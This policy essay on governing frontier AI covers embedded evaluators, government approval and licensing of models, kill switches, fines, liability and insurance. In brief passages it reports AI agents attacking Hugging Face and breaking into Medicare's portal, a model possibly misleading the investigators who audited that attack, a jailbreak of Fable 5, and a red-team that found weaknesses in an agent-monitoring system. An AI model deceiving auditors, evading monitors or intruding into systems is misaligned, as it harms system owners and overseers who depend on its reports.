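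The original plan gave the investigators only two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much larger set, covering agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to its author, and concluded that their records included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Wijk and colleagues say the return visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but a company with more to hide could have ended their access after two days.

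The investigators had more data than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Future auditors will probably need AI help too. They would do better to use a model from a different developer, or at least to compare answers from several models.

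### The promise to let evaluators stay

On 12 September 2026, two months after the attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged a more permanent arrangement, with outside evaluators embedded in the company. OpenAI soon promised to do the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access like an employee's, so they could observe training and talk to staff. The White House accord of 29 September also includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

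Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying Faculty directly, and already had a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but the joint business gives its parent company a reason to keep Anthropic happy, apart from the audit fee. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

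The two sides also disagreed about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the whole text.

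The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. But a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, as with the redacted details of the model that attacked Hugging Face. If the developer alone decides what to redact, readers can't tell whether it is protecting its methods or its reputation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an arbitrator with access to the full report could decide disputed cases.

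By autumn the companies had only partly carried out their pledges. In October Anthropic had named an evaluator but was still working out what the evaluator could see and how it would report, while OpenAI said it was finalising contracts. Meanwhile, METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, the second on 5 November. These checks were useful, but each covered one subject for a limited time, whereas an embedded evaluator is supposed to follow a company's work as it happens.

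METR doesn't depend on developers for income, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it needs them to give it access. That access had been improving before the attack. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received before. But a company that can end this access at will has some influence over even a well-funded evaluator.

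Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't easily judge who is right. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover reports to outside evaluators. A law requiring audits could protect those reports too.

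## Approval before release and the power to stop a model

An auditor who finds a model dangerous can only report it. Keeping the model off the market requires legal power. Before a model is released, governments can impose requirements ranging from notice, the weakest, to a licence to develop it, the strongest. They can combine any of these with the power to order a model's withdrawal.

| Rule | Who must prove what | If the authority misses its deadline |
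|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nobody proves anything; the developer supplies facts | The developer may release |
| Voluntary testing | Nobody proves anything; the developer may decline the test | The developer may release |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | The developer must submit the model, but needn't prove it safe | The law may allow release or grant more time |
| Approval | The developer must prove that the finished model is safe enough | The law may treat silence as consent or as refusal |
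| Licence to develop | The developer must prove, before training, that its plans are adequate | As for approval, but a delay holds up training too |
| Order to withdraw | The authority must normally prove that the model is dangerous | The model stays in use |

The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, because the side that has to prove its case then loses. An approval rule keeps a model off the market while its danger is unknown, whereas a rule that makes the government prove danger lets the model stay on sale. Deadlines have a similar effect. If a model is approved automatically when the regulator misses a deadline, the company doesn't have to wait for a slow office, but a government can also weaken the rule by hiring too few testers.

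### The summer of 2026

The United States had no law requiring approval of AI models when President Trump signed an order on them on 2 June 2026. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of hacking ability. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under one clause, the section on the framework cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

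A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful hacking model, Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to help with a cyberattack despite its safeguards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without an export licence. In his letter he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day.

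In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It understood that someone had asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that Fable had found minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow "jailbreak", all new releases would halt. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's letter contained no technical case to compare with Anthropic's account.

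On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to find and fix security risks on its own initiative, tell officials about malicious use, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also began routing some hacking-related requests to a weaker model.

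OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, Axios reported, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to a group of companies and told them the public would not see it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. A developer's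 own staff would have limited access to the model during the review, which would temporarily reduce the danger from internal use. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

Secrecy may also keep companies out of a voluntary scheme, because those that officials haven't briefed don't know what they would be agreeing to. People in the industry raised this concern in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

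### Was this licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government decided what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, without Congress passing a statute. OpenAI agreed to hold GPT-5.6 back two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so on this view its consent was voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, also called the arrangement "de facto licensing".

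The administration describes the same events as a security review and cooperation. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says he withdrew the controls after an evaluation of "diversion risks", an export-law term for the danger of technology reaching the wrong users. The White House still calls the framework voluntary, which is defensible on a narrow reading of the order. The clause about licensing limits only the section on the framework, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which include export controls.

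The licensing description fits Anthropic's case well because the company needed permission, faced penalties for acting without it, and had to negotiate for 18 days with no deadline for the government to answer. The government also didn't have to prove its case to anyone first, which reversed the usual burden for a withdrawal. The description fits OpenAI less well, because there is no public evidence of a threat and OpenAI never tested what would happen if it refused. Outsiders can't tell whether a company could decline a review under the August framework without consequences.

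Even people who think the government was right to act in June have reason to want a statute. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too, but warns that a president could secretly favour one company or political party. The worry is plausible. In a separate dispute, a judge ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The ruling doesn't show that the export controls had an improper motive, but published criteria and a right to go to court would make such a motive easier to detect.

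### From tiered licences to a court order

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes three licences. A developer would need the first before training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit a plan for managing risks and shutting the system down. A data centre would need the second if it could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. A company building an application on a licensed model would need the third, which would be approved automatically if the application added no significant capability. The regulator could revoke licences, delete AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

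The data-centre threshold of 10^17 operations per second is very low. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach it, and at that speed they would take just over three years to perform 10^25 operations. The low threshold would make it harder to hide a large training run by splitting it among small data centres, but the regulator would also have to license many universities and firms that will never train a frontier model.

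A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would be stricter at first. It would pause the training and release of systems above 10^25 operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. If Congress failed to fund the department, the pause would become a ban.

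OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint has the opposite default. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. The developer would publish the findings and its response, but could release the model whatever CAISI found. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the rule would be weakest when the agency was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. She does see a legitimate reason to deny officials a veto, which is to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its users.

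Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. The draft bill it circulated in the autumn would limit that power to foreseeable and imminent dangers that either put more than 50 people at risk of death or serious injury or threaten over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or models that escape control. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

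If this had been law in June, Lutnick could not have stopped Fable by letter. A judge would have asked how a few minor software flaws could lead to $1 billion in damage. That protects companies, including the one that wrote the draft, from arbitrary orders. But the government would have to prove an imminent disaster using evidence held mostly by the developer. The draft partly deals with this by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The developer could still pay those evaluators directly, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, so proving the risk would probably be harder than getting an order quickly.

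The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", without involving a judge at the first stage, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In September, senators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Under their plan, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By 4 December, Congress had not agreed on what a final bill should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

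### Being able to switch a model off

An order to stop a model is useless if the developer can't carry it out. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. They would have had to be able to stop the training and every copy or modified version under their control, which left out copies such as downloaded weights. They would also have had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company might by then depend on the model. The clause gave no official the power to shut down a model, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction if a developer broke the law.

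The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). These limits would probably have excluded an incident that OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, partly with an unreleased model.

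### The two errors of a gate

Any authority that can refuse a model will sometimes stop a safe one and sometimes pass a dangerous one. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It stops 16 dangerous models, misses four, and delays 98 safe ones. Only 16 of the 114 flagged models, or 14%, are dangerous, even though the test is fairly good.

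Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. Suppose releasing a dangerous model costs *D* on average and delaying a safe one costs *d*. The gate stops 16 dangerous models and delays 98 safe ones, so it is worthwhile if *D* is more than about six times *d*. A stricter test might catch 95% of dangerous models but flag 30% of safe ones. It would stop three more dangerous models and delay 196 more safe ones, so the added strictness is worthwhile only if *D* is more than about 65 times *d*. The table assumes that each delay costs $100 million.

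| Cost of releasing one dangerous model | Net benefit of the first test | Net benefit of the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | −$6.6 billion | −$25.6 billion |
| $1 billion | +$6.2 billion | −$10.4 billion |
| $10 billion | +$150.2 billion | +$160.6 billion |

People who expect AI accidents to resemble ordinary software failures will therefore oppose even a reasonably good approval requirement, while people who expect catastrophes will want a strict one. They can disagree about this even if they agree on how accurate the test is.

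A real regulator would have trouble learning these error rates, because it might see only ten frontier models a year. At the rates above, the first test would raise about one false alarm a year and catch a dangerous model about once every six years. Officials would probably hear a lot about the false alarms. But Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, observes that regulators are blamed when something they approved goes wrong, but not when they fail to approve something good. That gives them a reason to be stricter than the harms and benefits justify.

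### Drug approval after 1962

Since 1938 American drug companies have had to submit evidence that a new medicine is safe. Under the original law, a company could start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence inadequate, and each time she asked for more, the 60-day period restarted. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples.

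In 1962 Congress ended the rule that approved a drug automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days. It also required companies to prove that a drug worked, and gave the FDA more control over trials on people. Thalidomide is strong evidence for checking drugs before sale, but weaker evidence for the other two changes, because Kelsey blocked the drug under the old law. It also shows the danger of automatic approval, since a less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass.

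The new standard removed many useless medicines. By 1984 officials had reviewed 3,443 products approved under the old law and found 1,051 of them ineffective. The standard also had drawbacks. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 after it, and blamed the law for most of the drop. But Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas reported in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Because Britain had a decline too, something besides the American law must have been making new drugs harder to find.

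Estimates of the lives lost to delay are just as hard to interpret. The pharmacologist William Wardell argued in the 1970s that the heart drug practolol, available in Britain but not in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Britain then withdrew the drug from general use because it had seriously injured hundreds of patients.

The best evidence on speed comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in exchange for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA officials disputed their data. Both findings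 could be right, since hiring more reviewers can save lives even if rushing some decisions to meet a deadline leads to deaths.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter, who has spent much of his career studying the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether the agency's method would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as required experiments plus a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They doubt that simply copying the FDA's method would work. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, they think a changing model is harder to define as a product than a pill is. Regulators also don't know all the ways AI might do harm, or how likely each one is, and a harm may spread far beyond the person who chose to use the model. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with lighter rules could remove some of these obstacles.

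Their objections are strongest against a single decision on a finished product, and weaker against a temporary order to stop one model after a specific, demonstrated failure. Drug trials also produce evidence that AI testers lack. A company can give a drug to thousands of patients and count the injuries, but nobody can run a similar trial to count the catastrophes an AI model causes.

### Nuclear licensing

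American nuclear power is the usual example of how licensing can severely damage an industry. Korzekwa, summarising research by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger, says that safety oversight raised the cost of building US plants tenfold, and that restrictions on nuclear power have sometimes caused countries tens of billions of dollars in losses and thousands of deaths a year. He warns that his summary sounds more confident than he is.

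The cost of building nuclear plants in the United States rose enormously after about 1970, partly because of regulation. Officials changed requirements while plants were under construction, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so builders had to redo finished work. High interest rates also made every delay more expensive, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and many utilities ordered custom designs they had little experience building. France also had safety rules, but its costs rose much more gradually. Its single national utility built the same few designs repeatedly.

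Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation may have caused some of the soft costs, since inspections need paperwork and supervisors, but these findings make it hard to blame regulators for the whole tenfold increase.

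The order of the licences also mattered. American utilities used to need one licence to build a nuclear plant and another to run it. On Long Island, a utility spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham plant, but local governments refused to take part in evacuation planning. In 1989 the utility agreed to close the plant before it had operated commercially. Regulators then introduced a combined licence to settle most questions before construction. The Vogtle reactors in Georgia received one in 2012 but still finished about seven years late at more than twice the planned cost, so uncertainty about the second licence can't have been the only problem.

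An AI developer that needs approval only at the end might spend billions on a model it can't sell, a risk like the one Shoreham's owner faced. Regulators would also feel pressure to approve the model so that the money isn't wasted. A licence to develop would settle the requirements earlier, but officials would be judging a model that doesn't exist yet. They could instead agree on the tests and failing scores before training, and apply them at the end.

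Korzekwa also argues that by limiting the construction of nuclear plants, regulators slowed how quickly engineers learned to build them cheaply and safely. AI developers also learn about failures from use, so a blanket refusal could delay safety improvements as well as the product. Staged approval would allow some of that learning by starting with a small group of vetted users and widening access as results came in. Drug trials already work roughly this way, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in such a preview. But staging would not protect against a model that could cause a catastrophe while still inside the developer's own computers.

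## Fines, liability and insurance

A government can also let developers decide whether to release a model and make them pay if they decide badly. Fines and liability do this directly, while insurance turns an uncertain future bill for damages into a yearly premium. All three should make developers more careful before an accident happens, because they expect carelessness to cost them money.

For liability, the payment a developer can expect is

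*p* × *d* × *c* × min(*H*, *W*)

Here *p* is the chance of harm, *d* is the chance that someone traces the harm to the developer, and *c* is the chance that a court then holds the developer responsible. The last term is the harm or the developer's wealth, whichever is smaller. If any of these terms is close to zero, so is the incentive.

An AI system's misconduct can go unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal. Proving what caused a harm can be even harder. Suppose a gang attacks a hospital with help from two chatbots and some stolen code. To hold one chatbot's developer liable, the hospital would have to show that the attack would have failed without that chatbot, and a court might still blame only the gang.

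### Fines and inspections

European fines rise with the size of the company, unlike American ones. If a developer breaks the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model. China's interim measures set no fines and rely instead on older data and cybersecurity laws.

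Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. The table shows the most a company with that much annual revenue could owe.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $1.95 billion | 3% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0015% |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.0015% |
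| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.005% |

Such a company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If it cares only about money, it will obey a rule only when the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the cost of obeying. In California, it would spend no more than $1 million to avoid a single violation, even if it were certain to be caught. In the EU, it would spend up to $195 million if it had a 10% chance of being caught.

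American legislators have considered larger penalties. The first version of New York's RAISE Act set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, and California's vetoed SB 1047 tied its heaviest penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. As of early December 2026, no penalty under the current rules appears to have become public. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, and the European Commission has had the power to fine for only four months.

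Regulators also have to find violations before they can fine anyone, and there is good evidence that inspections help. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, studied inspections that California's workplace safety agency assigned at random in dangerous industries. It compared 409 workplaces chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, with no sign that it reduced jobs or sales, or put firms out of business.

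Because the agency randomly chose which workplaces to inspect, the inspections probably caused the improvement. Inspectors could also issue fines, so the study measures the combined effect of inspections and any fines that followed. It is weaker evidence about AI, because workplace injuries are common enough to count and inspectors can recognise hazards such as a missing machine guard. Still, it suggests that inspections could be a useful addition to California's SB 53, which has penalties but no inspection programme.

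### Harm larger than the company

A developer can't pay more than it is worth, even if the harm it causes is certain to be detected and proved. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $50 million. A $200 million precaution that halves the risk is therefore worth $500 million to society but only $25 million to the developer. The developer would have to be worth more than $400 billion for the precaution to save it money.

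Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it does "judgment-proof". In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered which AI companies could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI might or might not. His figures are from 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion. The leading start-ups could probably pay much more now, but few companies of any kind could pay $1 trillion.

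One proposed remedy is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under the usual American rule, negligence, the victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for treating frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals, which the law already considers abnormally dangerous.

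Strict liability has the advantage over negligence of giving companies more reason to develop new precautions. Under negligence, courts usually judge a company's care by what the rest of the industry does, so companies can limit their liability by keeping everyone's standards low, and they have little reason to invent precautions that nobody yet expects of them. Under strict liability, they pay for the harm they cause even when they have taken the usual precautions, so a new precaution can save them money.

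But strict liability only raises *c*, the chance of losing in court. The developer in the example still has only $50 billion to pay damages. A negligence rule could even give it a slightly stronger incentive to take the precaution. If a court accepted the precaution as reasonable care, taking it would remove the whole $50 million of expected liability, whereas under strict liability it would remove half. Both savings are far below the precaution's $200 million cost.

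### Punitive damages for near misses

Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think it should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it should play the leading role because it directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people.

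In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil proposes that developers who could not pay the full damages from a catastrophe should pay for the risk before one happens. When a model causes a smaller harm that might have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had taken.

In the example, the developer avoids paying for $950 million of the $1 billion in expected harm. Suppose its model also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a related $100 million accident. To make the developer pay that $950 million on average, a court would have to add $950 million ÷ 0.1, or $9.5 billion, to the damages for the accident. The developer could pay this amount. A precaution that halved both risks would save it about $505 million in expected damages, so spending $200 million on it would make sense.

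The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the jury put the chance of the catastrophe at 1 in 1 million, it would add $9.5 million instead of $9.5 billion. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did little lasting damage that anyone has reported, but some people would see the attack as a serious warning about loss of control. Under Weil's rule, a jury might have to estimate how likely such an attack was to end in catastrophe.

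Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil would therefore make the award depend heavily on how closely the two are linked. He concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his rule deters only disasters associated with likelier, smaller incidents, so it would not deter a catastrophe that came without any earlier sign of trouble.

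Trout's earlier paper *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that Weil's proposal would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Trout would prefer the government to insure developers against disasters that private insurers can't cover, and to charge each developer a premium based on its risk. The premium would work like a tax on risk, and the government could collect it before any accident. But officials would have to estimate the same unknown probability that a jury would under Weil's proposal.

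### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance provides money for victims and gives the insurer a reason to prevent accidents. It also leaves the insured company with less to lose, which can make it careless. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks and conditions outweigh this effect.

Insurance reduces harm in some industries and not in others. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm, while insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have increased it.

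He concludes that insurers prevent harm best when they have a few large clients and could lose a great deal on any one of them. If the first claim could ruin an insurer, the insurer can't wait for claims data and has to study the danger in advance. Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones, especially when they are mutuals, which belong to the companies they insure. A monopoly can also help, because in a competitive market an insurer that pays to make a client safer can then lose that client to a rival. The law must also be clear about who pays for harm, or an insurer may find it cheaper to hire lawyers to hide damaging evidence than to make its client safer.

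Trout was surprised to conclude that AI developers' lack of money to cover accidents is not the main reason they take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks three other causes matter more: competition for customers, overconfident founders, and safety research that also helps rivals who didn't pay for it. A single insurer for the whole industry could fund that research and set minimum precautions for every developer.

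Trout would make the few leading developers carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes, and would bar them from buying it from a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few of them to sell a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but he expects the market to fail much above $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual, or the government would have to force insurers to share the risk. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in this market growing, although he says the company didn't fund the paper.

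At an annual premium of 6% to 10% of coverage, $2 billion of insurance would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If the chance of a full claim were 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected payout would be $2 million a year, so developers would mostly be paying for the insurer's uncertainty. The policy would also cover just 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss, so its main value would have to come from what the insurer requires the developer to do.

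### What insurers don't know and won't cover

Car insurers learn from millions of crashes, but there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied the record of cyber insurance, expect insurers to struggle to price the risk of individual AI developers. Trout admits that this is a serious challenge, but replies that insurers can still refuse to cover a developer until it adopts a particular safeguard, and can charge more to developers that operate on a larger scale. Charging by scale would discourage reckless expansion but do little to reward careful engineering.

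Insurers also depend on losses being mostly independent. A fire in one town rarely spreads to others, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and a single flaw could hit them all in the same week. Insurers have coped with some losses of this kind. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, yet claims on American cyber policies that year came to only about 32% of premiums, a figure that leaves out much of the NotPetya loss because it fell on ordinary property policies. But the September 11 attacks and the Covid lockdowns caught insurers unprepared, and after September 11 the US government had to intervene to restore affordable terrorism insurance.

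Many insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Most policies had not mentioned AI, so insurers had probably been covering ordinary failures, such as a chatbot's false answers, without charging for them. Catastrophes were already mostly uninsured, because policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

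In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues urged governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for AI exclusions, and to insist on explicit insurance for AI risks when buying from frontier AI companies. Clear exclusions might help in the long run, since a company that knows it has no cover may look for a policy written for AI risks. But they also make insurers less likely to start supervising developers unless a law requires it.

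### The Price-Anderson Act

Insurers were just as reluctant to cover nuclear reactors in the 1950s. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry insurance and limited their liability. The limit was at first $560 million per accident, and the government guaranteed most of it. The industry has since taken over the government's share, and the limit has grown to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

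If an accident at a large American reactor did $10 billion of damage to the public, the plant's own insurance would pay the first $500 million. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme would split the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims might wait four years for the last of the money. For one accident, owners can owe at most about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge. Congress would decide whether to pay for any damage above the overall limit.

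The operator of a nuclear plant has to cover any damages that courts award to the public, even if a supplier made the faulty part. After a severe release of radiation, the operator also gives up most of its legal defences, which makes claims much simpler. During the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families sent back what they hadn't spent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total cost to insurers at about $71 million. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

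The scheme also encourages prevention. The specialist insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds, and each owner stands to lose money if another owner's reactor fails. But no accident has yet exceeded a plant's own insurance, so the shared layer is untested. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American liability limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

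Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because operators don't have to insure against damage above it. Supporters reply that it guarantees money for victims at little cost to taxpayers. The limit can be a subsidy and still help victims. A bankrupt operator couldn't pay unlimited damages anyway, so victims may well get more from a capped scheme that all the owners pay into.

Economists have found the subsidy hard to estimate. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, put it at $60 million per reactor a year before 1982. In a comment, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) said Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten, which would make it $6 million to $15 million. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, estimates it at about $600,000,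 less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The office cites a $500 billion accident expected three times in 100 million years, which works out at $15,000 a year. It doesn't explain the difference between the two figures.

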